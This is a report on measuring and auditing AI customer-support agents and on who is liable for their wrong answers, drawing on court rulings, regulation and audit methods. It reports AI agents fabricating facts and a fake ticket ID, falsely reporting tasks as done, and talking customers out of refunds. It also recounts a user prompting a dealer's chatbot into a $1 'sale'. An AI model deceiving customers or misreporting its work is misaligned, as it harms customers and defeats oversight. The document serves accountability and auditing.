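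A resolution rate can rise while the same wrong answer drives many customers away. Suppose a software company has the same weekly figures as the retailer, with 600 of its support agent's 900 conversations counted as resolved. A fault then leads another 100 customers to write in, and the support agent tells them all that the fault is company policy. Twenty ask to speak to staff, and 80 leave without replying.

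If the company counts silence as success, it now has 680 resolutions from 1,000 conversations. Its resolution rate has risen from 66.7% to 68%, and its bill, at $0.99 per resolution, has risen by $79.20. If 10 of the 80 silent customers cancel subscriptions costing $20 a month, the company loses $2,400 a year. Its subscription records include those cancellations, but its resolution rate doesn't.

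Customers who leave also stop contacting support, so cancellations can improve the recontact rate. To notice the problem, the company would have to compare the cancellation rate among customers who asked about the fault with its usual cancellation rate. Even then, it would need to separate the effect of the bad answer from that of the fault, which is difficult in Cursor's case too.

Public complaints exposed Sam's mistake within days, perhaps because programmers post readily on Reddit and the rule affected many of them. In a quieter case, Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer and co-founder of a health-technology company, told *Fortune* about an error message that wouldn't go away. Support sent the same standard reply several times, probably written by AI, but it didn't solve the problem and Warrick stopped using the product. If a customer in that position also stops replying, the final message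 could count as an assumed resolution.

There is no evidence of how Cursor counted either customer's conversation. Posting on Reddit doesn't reopen a support ticket, so under a 24-hour rule the conversation could have counted as resolved while the customer who received Sam's email was telling other programmers to leave Cursor.

### Incidents in 2026

Companies have had similar problems since. In July 2026, CX Foundation (2026) reported that Who Gives A Crap, a toilet paper company, had taken its AI support agent offline after it gave misinformation. According to CXM's *Toilet Paper, a Typo, and a Customer Service AI Agent*, the company shut the software down as soon as someone pointed out the error. It then found and fixed the cause, but was still deciding what part AI should play in its customer support.

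Both publications also describe an incident at Facebook in April. A customer had been trying for days to get a routine account update, and Facebook's support agent gave a ticket number that didn't exist. When the customer questioned it, the software replied, "I generated a fake case ID to play along and provide a response". If the account is accurate, that reply confirms the number was false, but it isn't reliable evidence of why the model produced it, because language models can generate plausible explanations for their mistakes just as they generate other text.

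These two reports come from the customer service trade press and don't show how common such incidents are. But an invented ticket number is especially hard to detect from a resolution rate, because it gives the customer a reason to wait. If this customer had waited, the log would have contained a request, an answer and no follow-up, even though no staff member would have known there was a case.

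## Who is liable when a support agent is wrong

The tribunal decision that made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's mistake does not bind other courts. Since then, courts in Germany and China have ruled on false statements by AI, the UK's consumer regulator has published guidance on AI agents, and California and Utah have barred one possible defence. These developments mostly concern what a company that uses an AI agent owes its customers. Whether the company can recover its loss from the vendor depends largely on their contract.

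### A clinic's chatbot and its invented specialists

On 12 May 2026, the Higher Regional Court of Hamm, in Germany, ruled on the case closest to Air Canada's. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, had sued Aesthetify, a company that offers minor cosmetic treatments. A chatbot on Aesthetify's website answered questions and booked appointments.

In April 2025 someone asked the company's chatbot three questions about the qualifications of the two doctors who run the company, known publicly as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. The chatbot gave the doctors three different specialist titles. Neither doctor held the first title, and the other two don't exist. After each answer, it offered to book an appointment. A booking would have counted as a success in most support statistics.

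| Aesthetify's argument | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| The chatbot works autonomously, so no person decided what it would answer | The company chose to use it and could set limits on its answers |
| An outside firm built and trained it, using only accurate texts | The company is responsible for its contractor, and should have expected that the chatbot might invent an answer |
| Nobody could have foreseen these errors | Patients considering cosmetic treatment were obviously going to ask about qualifications |
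| Customers know that AI makes mistakes and would check the doctors' profiles | The company had no evidence of this, and many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's |

The court treated the answers as Aesthetify's own conduct, so the association didn't have to prove that the company had been careless. The court discussed foreseeability only to show that Aesthetify would also have lost under a more lenient rule.

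The court's main evidence that Aesthetify controlled the chatbot was how easily the company fixed the fault. After the association complained, Aesthetify had the chatbot switched off, then added an instruction to answer neutrally and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. But a company that can block a known error can't necessarily prevent every unknown one. The court's reasoning is more convincing for questions that customers are bound to ask, such as whether a doctor is qualified or a ticket is refundable, than for unusual ones. The court left open what would happen if a user had provoked the false answer with a leading question.

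Aesthetify must stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. It also has to pay the association €260 for sending a warning letter. No patient had to show a loss, because German unfair competition law prohibits misleading statements that could influence a purchase. A patient who wanted compensation would have to bring a separate claim.

DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) says the court held the two doctors responsible, but the judgment is against their company. The law firm also suggests that courts may in effect be making companies strictly liable (liable without fault) for what their chatbots tell people. That describes Hamm better than Air Canada, where the tribunal asked whether the airline had taken reasonable care.

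The Hamm ruling may not stand. The court allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, and CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026) listed the judgment as not final in June. DLA Piper knew of no similar US decision that month. In *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026) found no reported South African case as of October, but they think courts there could plausibly follow the Air Canada reasoning.

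### Google's AI Overviews

Aesthetify's chatbot was answering questions about Aesthetify, whereas Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, draw mostly on websites that Google doesn't run. A regional court in Munich nevertheless ruled on 28 May 2026 that the overviews were Google's own statements (LG München I, 2026).

Two related publishing companies brought the case. When someone searched for the publisher's name with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview answered yes. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies. None of the pages it cited made that link, and the first didn't mention the publishers.

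German courts usually treat a search engine as an intermediary that becomes liable only after someone reports an obvious violation. The Munich court refused to extend this protection to Google's AI overviews because they reworded and restructured the material and, "above all", contained claims that appeared in no source. Google could have checked the summary against the pages it cited. The court added that people can use the internet without AI summaries, so protecting the summaries is less important than protecting search.

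The court was also concerned that the publishers would otherwise have had no adequate remedy, because they couldn't sue the cited websites over a claim those websites had never made.

Google argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The court answered that a false statement isn't excused because readers can disprove it. It compared the overview to a newspaper's front page, which many people read without turning to the article inside. Air Canada made a similar argument, that the customer could have checked the page its chatbot linked to, and also lost.

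The ruling is an interim injunction. The court did not decide whether Google must check a statement only after a complaint, because the publishers had complained and a similar summary still appeared eight days later. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* reports that the publishers lost on two of the statements, one of which appeared in neither overview. Google told The Decoder that the decision was not yet final (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026), and Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported the next day that Google would appeal.

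In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) argues that German courts are converging on this position from different areas of law, citing rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm. However, the Frankfurt court accepted only in principle that Google could be liable. PPC Land reports that it dismissed the claim because the summary in question was not false.

A Berlin court sided with Google four days after the Munich ruling. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected to AI answers that pointed shoppers to cheaper imitations of its scents. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) explains that the answers stayed close to the linked search results and that the court saw them as a search format, not as Google's own advertising. The Berlin case concerned trade marks, so it doesn't contradict the Munich ruling, but it suggests that a faithful summary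 is safer than one that adds its own claims.

A company that deploys a support agent is usually in a weaker legal position than Google. Like Google's system, the agent rewrites its sources, but the company normally wrote those sources itself, and the answers are about the company's own products. The company could hardly claim to be passing on someone else's information, except perhaps when the agent accurately repeats a courier's tracking data or a manufacturer's manual.

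### The chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

The Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result from the Air Canada case in a dispute over a general-purpose chatbot. According to Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors*, a user asked about university admissions, and the chatbot invented a campus of a real university and insisted that the campus existed. When the user produced evidence, the chatbot promised to pay 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong and suggested suing in the Hangzhou court. The user sued there, but for only 9,999 yuan.

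The court dismissed the claim, and the ruling is final because neither side appealed. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, dates the ruling to December 2025, but Liang, a director at the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.

The promise didn't bind the chatbot, because an AI system isn't a legal person and can't commit itself to anything. It didn't bind the developer either, because the developer hadn't used the chatbot to express any intention to pay. The court also found that the user couldn't reasonably rely on the promise, because such software is unpredictable.

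On the separate question of the false information about the campus, the court classified the chatbot as a service, not a product, so the user had to prove that the developer was at fault. The developer had put warnings on the welcome page, in the user agreement and in the chat interface, and it showed that it had taken common technical steps to improve accuracy. The user hadn't shown any loss either.

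| | Air Canada | Hangzhou |
|---|---|---|
| Who provided the chatbot | An airline, for its own customers | A developer, for general use |
| False statement | The airline's own refund rule | A university campus, then a promise of compensation |
| Evidence of care | None about how the chatbot worked | Warnings and technical safeguards |
| Reliance | Moffatt bought full-price tickets | The error did not affect the user's later decisions |
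| Loss | Part of two fares | None shown |

Fault mattered in both cases, but only the developer in Hangzhou offered evidence that it had taken care.

The Hangzhou ruling might not protect a Chinese retailer whose support agent misstated its returns policy. The court reasoned that a developer can't check answers to unpredictable questions about every subject, but a retailer's agent answers a much narrower range of questions, often from documents the retailer wrote. If the retailer also lets the agent issue refunds, it is much harder to argue that the software doesn't express the retailer's intentions. The customer would still have to show that they relied on the misstatement and suffered a loss.

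### When a mistaken promise becomes a contract

A customer who can prove that a promise was part of a contract may not need to prove carelessness. The customer can also recover a different amount under contract law than for negligent misrepresentation. Suppose a support agent tells a shopper that a laptop includes a free repair plan worth $60, and the shopper buys it. If the plan is part of the contract, the shopper can demand the plan or $60. If the claim is for misrepresentation, the retailer could argue that the shopper would have bought the laptop anyway and lost nothing.

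In English law and the systems derived from it, an offer can bind a company if a reasonable person would take it seriously, whatever the company privately intended. That test doesn't require staff to have approved each offer. A shop that sells through an automated website would have trouble arguing that a discount offered in its own chat window is different.

The main exception is an error that the customer noticed or must have noticed. In the 1939 English case *Hartog v Colin & Shields*, a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound after negotiating a price per piece. There were about three skins to a pound, so the offer was roughly a third of the intended price. The court refused to enforce it because a buyer in the trade must have known it was a mistake.

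The errors that are hardest for customers to spot are also the ones a company is most likely to have to honour. A $15 credit for a late parcel looks like an ordinary gesture, while a $15,000 credit is obviously a mistake. Many promises fall between those extremes. If an agent promises a 60-day return period when the real one is 30 days, the customer has no particular reason to doubt it, because other shops offer 60.

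A customer who tricks the software has a much weaker case. In December 2023 a user told the chatbot at a California Chevrolet dealer to agree with everything, then got it to "sell" a new car for $1. The dealer didn't hand over the car, and no court ruled on it. The user would have had trouble claiming to have honestly believed the offer was real.

English contract law also usually requires both sides to give something. If a support agent offers a free gift after the customer has paid, the promise may not be a contract because the customer gave nothing for it. But if the customer drops a genuine complaint in return for a credit, that can be enough to make the credit binding. A company could therefore have to honour a compensation offer that its policy didn't allow. Models in simulated complaints often offered money before they knew what had happened.

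### Consumer law in the UK, California and Utah

The UK's consumer regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, says in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that a business is responsible for an AI agent as it is for an employee, even if another company designed or supplied the software. Customers don't always have to sue, because the regulator can fine a business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, and the business may have to compensate them.

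Under the guidance, a business must answer customers accurately about prices, products and their rights, and it must not make those rights difficult to use. A support agent that talks customers out of valid refunds could therefore raise its containment rate by breaking the law. Someone with suitable experience should regularly read the agent's conversations, including its refund decisions, and the business should correct faults quickly, especially those that affect many people. The business should also tell customers that they are dealing with AI if this might affect their decisions, a rule under which Cursor's "Sam" would have been a problem.

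A resolution rate would be poor evidence that a company had done any of this. The guidance covers whether the agent applied the right refund deadline and paid the right amount, and a rate based on customers' silence measures neither. But the guidance isn't itself a law, and a court would have to decide what the underlying rules required in a particular case.

California has taken a narrower approach. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added *CIV § 1714.46* to the California Civil Code. In lawsuits over harm allegedly caused by AI, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" the AI can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and the rule took effect in January 2026.

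California's AB 316 doesn't make companies liable for every AI mistake. The customer still has to prove their case, and the defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was partly to blame. A deploying company could point to a vendor's faulty update, and the vendor could point to an out-of-date help article, but neither could blame the software itself. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill listed labour unions among its supporters and the California Chamber of Commerce among its opponents.

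Utah's rule is older and applies to the consumer laws that a state agency enforces. Under *S.B. 226*, in force since 7 May 2025, it is no defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement, carried out the unlawful act or helped with it. The rule is now in section 13-77-102 of the Utah Code.

Gephardt reports in *Utah lawmakers bolster AI consumer protection laws* that a state official invited complaints from customers when a company wouldn't honour something its chatbot had promised them. Fines can reach $2,500 per violation. If the state counted each wrong answer as a separate violation, a company whose agent gave the same wrong answer to 200 customers could be fined up to $500,000.

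### Lost money and access to staff in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive is unlikely to help most customers who get a wrong answer. It covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Someone harmed by a defective product can claim from its manufacturer without proving carelessness, so a customer could claim from a support agent's vendor. But the directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data not used professionally. It doesn't cover purely financial loss, such as an overpaid fare or a missing refund.

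The directive could matter if a support agent told a customer that a faulty heater was safe to use and the heater then caused a fire. Even then, the vendor might argue that the advice was information, which the directive doesn't treat as a product. For ordinary money disputes, customers will still rely on national contract and consumer law.

EU law gives customers access to a person only in certain situations:

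- **Financial services bought at a distance.** Since June 2026, a customer dealing with a chatbot or similar tool has been able to ask for a person before signing a contract, and in justified cases afterwards.
- **Significant automated decisions.** When a company makes a decision with legal or similarly serious effects entirely by computer, data protection law generally lets the person affected ask for human review. A refused loan is a typical example, but a refused $20 refund would probably not qualify.
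- **Online platforms and other intermediaries.** The Digital Services Act requires them to offer users a means of contact that doesn't rely only on automated tools.

A shop that sells its own shoes online may fall outside all three. If one of these rights does apply, a company that hides how to reach staff in order to raise its containment rate could be breaking the law.

### What the vendor's contract leaves with the company

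These rules don't settle whether the vendor or the deploying company ultimately bears the cost. In Hamm, an outside firm had built the chatbot, but the court had to decide only whether Aesthetify was responsible to the public. Whether Aesthetify could recover its costs from that firm was a matter between the two of them.

Business software contracts usually deal with liability for wrong answers through three kinds of terms. In an accuracy disclaimer, the vendor declines to promise correct output. A liability cap limits what the vendor must pay if it breaks the contract, often to the fees from the previous 12 months. An indemnity is a promise to cover certain claims by other people. For example, a copyright indemnity covers claims that the software infringes a copyright, but it doesn't cover a wrong answer about refunds.

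These terms can matter a lot to the retailer with 1,000 contacts a week. At $594 a week for 600 resolutions, it would pay $30,888 a year for Fin. If the support agent gave 200 customers the same wrong answer, each lost $200, and the retailer had to compensate all of them, it would owe $40,000, which is more than it pays for Fin in a year.

| Contract term | The vendor pays | The retailer bears |
|---|---|---|
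| No promise about accuracy | $0 | $40,000 |
| A refund of the $0.99 charge for each wrong answer | $198 | $39,802 |
| Liability for the vendor's errors, up to 12 months' fees | $30,888 | $9,112 |
| An indemnity for all customer claims over wrong answers | $40,000 | $0 |

These contracts are invented, and a large bank can negotiate better terms than a small shop that accepts the vendor's standard ones. But the second row weakens the argument that outcome pricing makes a vendor share the risk, because the vendor has at most 99 cents at stake in an answer that may cost a customer $200.

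A cap also helps only if the retailer can prove that the vendor broke a promise. If the contract includes an accuracy disclaimer, the vendor may not have made one. The vendor might also argue that the error came from the retailer's own documents, and the logs that could settle the dispute may be on the vendor's system.

### Where the loss should fall

Vendors control the model, the test for handing a conversation to staff, and the timing of updates. A small retailer can't inspect any of these in detail. The Munich court held Google responsible partly because only Google could influence the algorithms behind its overviews. Google both built that system and offered it to the public, but with a support agent, one company usually builds the system and another offers it to customers. Insofar as liability depends on who can change the model, the Munich reasoning suggests that the vendor is responsible.

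Bhardwaj (2026), in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots*, also argues that companies that make chatbots should be accountable for the harm their chatbots cause. There is an economic case for this when many companies deploy a model with the same fault. If an error in the model costs each of 1,000 companies $100 a year, and finding it would cost each company $150, none has a financial reason to look. The vendor could fix it for all of them for $20,000 and prevent $100,000 of harm a year, but it is more likely to do so if it has to pay for that harm.

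The case for leaving liability with deploying companies is partly that vendors can't independently check those companies' policies. A vendor can't tell whether a shop changed its return period last week, but the shop can correct its help article in a few minutes. The shop also decides which tasks to automate and how easily customers can reach staff. If the vendor paid for every mistake, the shop would have less reason to keep its documents up to date.

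*You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the security writer Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that an AI agent acts for whoever deploys it, and that a company would be liable if it had hired people to write the same false statements. This is a good argument for giving customers a claim against the company they dealt with, since they may not know which vendor supplied the software. It doesn't follow that the company should bear the whole cost in the end.

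A sensible division of liability would let the customer claim from the deploying company, which could then recover the money from the vendor if the vendor caused the error. The deploying company would pay for errors caused by an outdated article or a refund limit it set too high. The vendor would pay if the model added a rule found in no document, or if an update made the agent guess more often. California's law leaves room for this division because a defendant can present evidence of another party's fault. The companies could also write it into their contract, but they would need to keep records of the documents, settings and model version behind each answer.

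More liability for vendors could make support agents more cautious. Suppose a vendor earns $0.99 for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, but must cover the customer's $200 loss if the customer claims. If *c* is the share of misled customers who claim, answering is worthwhile for the vendor only when the chance of being right is above:

200*c* ÷ (0.99 + 200*c*)

If every misled customer claimed compensation, the software would need to have a more than 99.5% chance of being right before answering. If only one in 100 claimed, about 67% would be enough. The first threshold might send many easy questions to staff, but the second would still allow answers with up to about a one-in-three chance of being wrong. Liability is therefore a weak deterrent when customers don't discover that an answer was wrong, whichever company has to pay.

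### Insurance for AI mistakes

Insurance can cover some of the liability that the contract leaves with the deploying company, but an ordinary policy may not. General liability policies mainly cover injury, property damage and certain other harms such as defamation, so covering a customer's purely financial loss usually requires a separate professional or technology policy. Insurers have also begun to exclude AI. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. If an insurer has added one, the policy may not cover defamation by the company's AI support agent.

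Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. It could pay, for example, if a chatbot's accuracy fell from 95% to 85%. A chatbot that was 85% accurate from the start would give customers just as many wrong answers, but its performance would not have dropped. To use such a policy, a company needs to know its support agent's initial accuracy, which containment and resolution rates don't measure.

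## How a deploying company can audit outcomes

To measure how often its support agent solves cases, a deploying company has to take a set of conversations and check what happened to the customers afterwards. It can do this in seven steps.

| Step | Failures it can catch | Failures it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define a solved case and keep the old metrics | A rate that rises because someone changed the formula | Everything else |
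| 2. Check a random sample of contained conversations | Wrong answers, including those that customers believe | Rare but severe errors |
| 3. Read extra conversations on risky subjects | Severe errors on those subjects | Severe errors on subjects that seemed safe |
| 4. Match promises to records | Unpaid refunds, unchanged orders, wrong amounts | Wrong answers that involve no action |
| 5. Link contacts across channels | Customers who came back by phone or email | Customers who gave up |
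| 6. Survey people who met only the support agent | Customers who gave up | Customers who still believe a wrong answer |
| 7. Send a random share of contacts to staff | Extra cancellations, complaints and recontacts | Differences too small for the number of customers |

In the retailer's week, 250 of the 600 conversations that ended without staff left the case unsolved. Checking answers against the policy should find most of the 100 customers who believed a wrong answer. Linking each customer's contacts should find most of the 60 who came back. A survey offers the best chance of finding the 90 who gave up.

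### Define a solved case first

Before anyone reads a conversation, the company should settle in writing anything the definition of a solved case leaves unclear. For example, it has to decide whether a correct refusal counts as solved and how many days to wait before checking that the problem ended.

Two people should then judge the same 50 or so conversations separately. Their raw agreement is a flattering measure, because two people who guessed would also agree fairly often. Gupta and colleagues use Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement expected by chance:

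κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

If each reader marks 58% of conversations as solved, they would agree by chance about 51% of the time (0.58² + 0.42²). Readers who agree on 80% of conversations would then have a kappa of about 0.59. Gupta and colleagues give 0.8 as an example of high agreement, so these readers should discuss the conversations they disagreed on and make the definition of "solved" more precise. Nubank requires a minimum level of agreement between people before it trusts a model to judge the same criterion.

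The company should keep reporting the old metrics beside the new one for at least a few months. Otherwise, the retailer's reported resolution rate would suddenly fall from 66.7% to 38.9%, and a manager might conclude that the support agent had broken. Saving the vendor's raw counts each month also protects the company when the vendor changes a formula, as Intercom and Zendesk did in 2026.

Changing vendors can also make resolution rates impossible to compare, because the new vendor may define a resolution differently. According to CX Foundation (2026), the vendor Crescendo counts a resolution when a ticket is closed and the customer's satisfaction rose during the conversation. By that rule, a case might count as resolved even if the customer arrived furious and left annoyed. A company that keeps its own count of solved cases could still compare the two vendors.

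### Check a random sample

Suppose the retailer grows to a million contacts a year with the same proportions, so 600,000 conversations end without involving staff. It draws 400 of these at random. The readers shouldn't see which ones the vendor counted as resolved, because that could influence their verdicts.

The sample should come from the company's own export of raw conversations, since a dashboard may leave some out. CraftedStays' *When Your AI Support Tool Isn't Actually Supporting Your Customers* describes an audit by a company that provides websites for holiday-rental hosts. The audit found 270 conversations in Intercom's raw data, while Fin's dashboard listed 239 for the same period.

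Readers should check each answer against the policy in force that day, so the company has to keep dated copies. If a shop cut its returns period from 60 days to 30 on 1 November, "60 days" was the right answer only through 31 October. They should use the policy itself instead of the help article the support agent searched, because an out-of-date article is one of the faults they are looking for. Nubank gives each part of its support agent's instructions a separate version number, which would help trace a wrong answer to the change that caused it.

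A correct answer is not enough for a solved case. For each of the 400, the readers also look up any promised action and any later contact, and ask the customer if the result is still unclear. They find that 233 cases were solved, which is 58%. The margin of error, at the usual 95% confidence level, is:

1.96 × √(0.58 × 0.42 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

The support agent therefore probably solves between 53% and 63% of contained conversations. Since 60% of all contacts end without staff, that is roughly 32% to 38% of all contacts.

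The margin of error hardly depends on how many conversations the company has, only on how many it reads, so the original retailer, with about 31,000 contained conversations a year, would also need to read about 400. Comparisons over time are less precise. Between two samples of 400, a difference of up to about 7 points could be due to chance, so a rise from 58% to 62% wouldn't show that the service had improved.

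Some customers won't answer, and if their cases stay unclear, the company should report them as unknown. If 233 cases were solved, 127 were not and 40 were unknown, the solved share of the sample could be anywhere from 58% to 68%. Leaving out the 40 unknown cases would give 65% and hide that range.

A language model can read far more conversations than people can, but the company must first measure the model's error rates on cases like these, where the outcome is known.

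### Look for severe errors separately

Suppose none of the 400 conversations has a severe error, such as unsafe advice or a mistake that costs the customer more than $500. This is only slightly reassuring, because if 0.75% of all contained conversations had such an error, a sample of 400 would still include none about 5% of the time (0.9925⁴⁰⁰). The usual shortcut for estimating this rate is to divide 3 by the sample size. Across 600,000 conversations a year, that rate would mean 4,500 severe errors.

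To lower that upper limit to 60 a year, the company would have to read about 30,000 random conversations and find no severe errors. It makes more sense to read extra conversations on topics where a mistake would do the most harm, such as large refunds, closed accounts or product safety. The company should also check the answers to its most common questions and to any question affected by a recent policy change, because a support agent can give thousands of people the same wrong answer.

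For example, suppose there are 600 severe errors a year, and 480 of them occur in 12,000 conversations about large refunds and closed accounts. A random sample of 400 from all 600,000 conversations would contain no severe errors about two thirds of the time. A random sample of 400 from the 12,000 would contain about 16.

Those 16 errors would suggest about 480 severe errors in the risky group the company chose to sample. The 4% error rate would not apply to all conversations, because the group was chosen for its risk. The other 588,000 conversations need their own random sample, and even if 400 of them contained no severe errors, there could still be up to about 4,400 in the rest. The company should report the two results separately.

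### Match promises to records

In October 2026, a contributor to evidueMaker's discussion on Intercom's forum suggested an audit for support agents that can issue refunds or cancel subscriptions. The company compares resolved conversations that triggered an action with the records in the system that should have logged it, such as the payment processor Stripe. It flags any case where the agent told the customer the action was done but the record hasn't changed.

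Starting the search with triggered actions is a good method, but it misses cases where a support agent promises a refund without ever trying to issue it. The company should also search the text of the replies for phrases such as "your refund is on its way". Software can do most of this work, so the company can check every conversation instead of a sample.

An audit should check that each refund has the right customer, amount and account, not just that a refund exists. It should also look for changes that nobody requested. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) tested models on 507 simulated business tasks in *One Success Isn't Reliability* and checked the final records after each attempt. On average, 10% of a model's failures involved a change that went through but was wrong, such as an update to the wrong record. In some of these cases, the model still reported success.

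The company also has to wait until the promised date has passed before it checks. If the support agent tells customers to allow ten working days for a refund, a payment that is missing after three days doesn't show that the refund failed.

### Find customers who came back another way

Fin's resolution reports cover only contacts within Intercom, so the company has to link records from other channels itself. Another contributor to the forum discussion set out how to do this in November 2026:

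1. Export the conversations that Fin resolved, with the customer's email address or account number and the time of the resolution.
2. Export the contacts from email, phone and any other channel, with the same details.
3. Put email addresses and phone numbers into one format, or use an account number if every system has it.
4. Match the customers, and flag anyone who made contact through another channel within 72 hours. Repeat this for seven days.
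5. Read a sample of the flagged contacts and mark each as the same issue or a new one.

The company should also flag new chats in the original channel. In *Calculate recontact rate after (assumed) AI resolution*, Osmundsen (2026) asked Intercom to count a new conversation within a chosen period as a recontact, and Intercom marked the request as released in June. The feature would help identify customers who start another chat, but not those who phone a separate call centre.

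Suppose the retailer flags 90,000 contacts within seven days, which is 15% of its contained conversations. Staff read 300 of them and find that 200 concern the same issue as the original conversation. The retailer then estimates 60,000 recontacts, or 10% of contained conversations, with a range of about 55,000 to 65,000. If staff didn't read the sample, the retailer would blame the support agent for about 30,000 customers who had a new question.

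The figure can also be too low, because the company may not match a chat from a personal email address to the same person's later call from an office phone. The 72-hour window is best for finding answers that failed immediately. The seven-day window also includes people who tried the advice and waited, but it picks up more unrelated contacts. Neither window is long enough for a refund due in ten working days, so the company still needs to check its payment records.

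### Survey people who met only the support agent

The Social Security Administration's survey left out callers who had dealt only with automation, the group an audit most needs to hear from. The company should choose customers at random from the conversations that the AI agent handled without passing them to a person, including customers who simply stopped replying. About a week later, it should ask them whether the problem is solved and whether they had to do anything else to fix it. By then, some customers who believed a wrong answer will have discovered the mistake.

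Low response rates are the main weakness of surveys. CraftedStays reports that Fin's customer experience score for its account came from 21 ratings in 239 conversations. Suppose the retailer surveys 1,000 people, 200 reply, and 140 of them say their problem is solved. That is 70% of those who replied, but the share for all 1,000 could range from 14%, if none of the 800 who didn't reply had their problem solved, to 94%, if all of them did.

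The company can learn more by phoning a small random group of the customers who didn't answer its survey than by sending the survey to more people, since a larger survey would still miss those who don't reply. It can also check whether the customers who didn't answer contacted support again or cancelled more often than those who did.

### Send a random share of contacts to staff

Even a complete count of the cases an AI agent solved doesn't show whether staff would have done better. Comparing the agent's results with those of staff on their usual cases is unfair to staff, because they get the harder ones. The company can remove that difference by randomly assigning cases to the agent or to staff.

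*Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) offers a useful model for an audit, although it tested a sales agent and Tannenbaum works for the company behind it. On 20 websites with live chat, software randomly assigned visitors to human staff, one of two AI agents or no agent, and returning visitors stayed in the same group. The comparison with staff included only visitors who first arrived while staff were working. Refunds and cancellations were deducted from revenue until 30 days after the study ended. Before launch, the assignment system was also run without any agent to check that it didn't create differences between the groups, and it passed on 98 of the 100 sites in the wider study.

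A support audit should also follow that design in counting customers by the group they were assigned to. A customer assigned to the AI agent stays in its group even after asking for human staff. Otherwise, the company could improve the agent's results by having it hand off every difficult case.

The main outcomes to compare are recontacts, complaints, cancellations and refunds. Fewer refunds could mean that the support agent prevented mistakes or that it talked customers out of money they were owed. The company has to check a sample of cases against its refund policy to tell which.

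The comparison should also include the contacts that the software never handles, because automation can affect those too. In the experiment on Alibaba's Taobao platform, Wang and colleagues randomised staff members instead of customers. Ratings for the standard chats that the AI agent could take fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the remaining chats, which made up 94% of the total, rose by 0.09 points, apparently because staff could give them more attention. The average rating across all chats did not change significantly.

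These experiments need many customers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in cancellations from 2% to 2.5%, the retailer would need about 14,000 customers in each of two equal groups. Detecting a rise in recontacts from 10% to 12% would take about 3,800 in each. The smaller retailer, whose support agent answers 900 contacts a week, would need seven months for the cancellation test even if it sent half of those contacts to staff. It would do better to measure recontacts and read more conversations.

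### What companies have found

Published audits have produced very different results. The Fin user mentioned earlier found only a handful of wrongly counted resolutions among about 2,000 conversations a month, mostly blamed the customers for them, and called such cases "just the cost of doing business".

A company can't tell from a transcript alone whether the customer was at fault. A customer may fail to follow instructions because a step is missing or a button has moved, and a customer who rejects an answer may know that it doesn't apply to their account. The company can test this by grouping the failures by help article. If one customer in 50 fails at a step, the customer may have made a mistake, but if 20 in 50 fail at the same step, the article probably needs rewriting. The company could also have someone who doesn't know the product try the instructions.

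The low count also needs checking. The user mentioned customers who came back through another channel but didn't describe how the audits found them. If the reviewers noticed these customers only by chance, there may be many more.

CraftedStays had a much worse result, with Fin's dashboard showing a resolution rate of 84.5% for the 60 days ending in January 2026, while the company's own analysis found that Fin had handled only 11.5% of conversations correctly without staff. These percentages have different denominators. Fin's is 87 resolutions out of the 103 conversations it was involved in, and the company's is about 31 out of all 270. Fin's 87 resolutions are 32% of all 270 conversations, so the gap between Fin's figure and the company's 11.5% is still large, but much smaller than the original percentages suggest.

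The company's other numbers also conflict. It says staff had to correct Fin in 177 conversations, but the dashboard shows Fin involved in only 103. Even if Fin took part in all 31 conversations missing from the dashboard, the total would be only 134. Either the dashboard defines involvement very narrowly, or the audit counted some ordinary staff replies as corrections. Claude, an AI model, read the conversations, and the company doesn't report checking its verdicts by hand. Having a person read 50 of the conversations would have helped show which explanation is right.

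### Test before launch

An audit finds mistakes after they have reached customers. Companies can catch some of them earlier by testing the support agent with a language model playing the customer. The agent uses simulated tools in these tests, so it doesn't issue real refunds.

Nubank uses simulated conversations to choose which versions of its support agent to try on real customers. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated and real conversations for four versions. The simulation ranked the best and worst versions correctly but swapped the middle two. Four versions are too few to show how reliable the simulated ranking is. Running 100 simulated conversations takes less than ten minutes.

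The simulated customers wrote much more than real ones. In 89% of real conversations the customer wrote no more than 50 words in total, compared with 22% of simulated ones. Real customers who say little may give the support agent less information. Because the tools were simulated, the tests also couldn't show whether the bank's own systems would carry out an action correctly.

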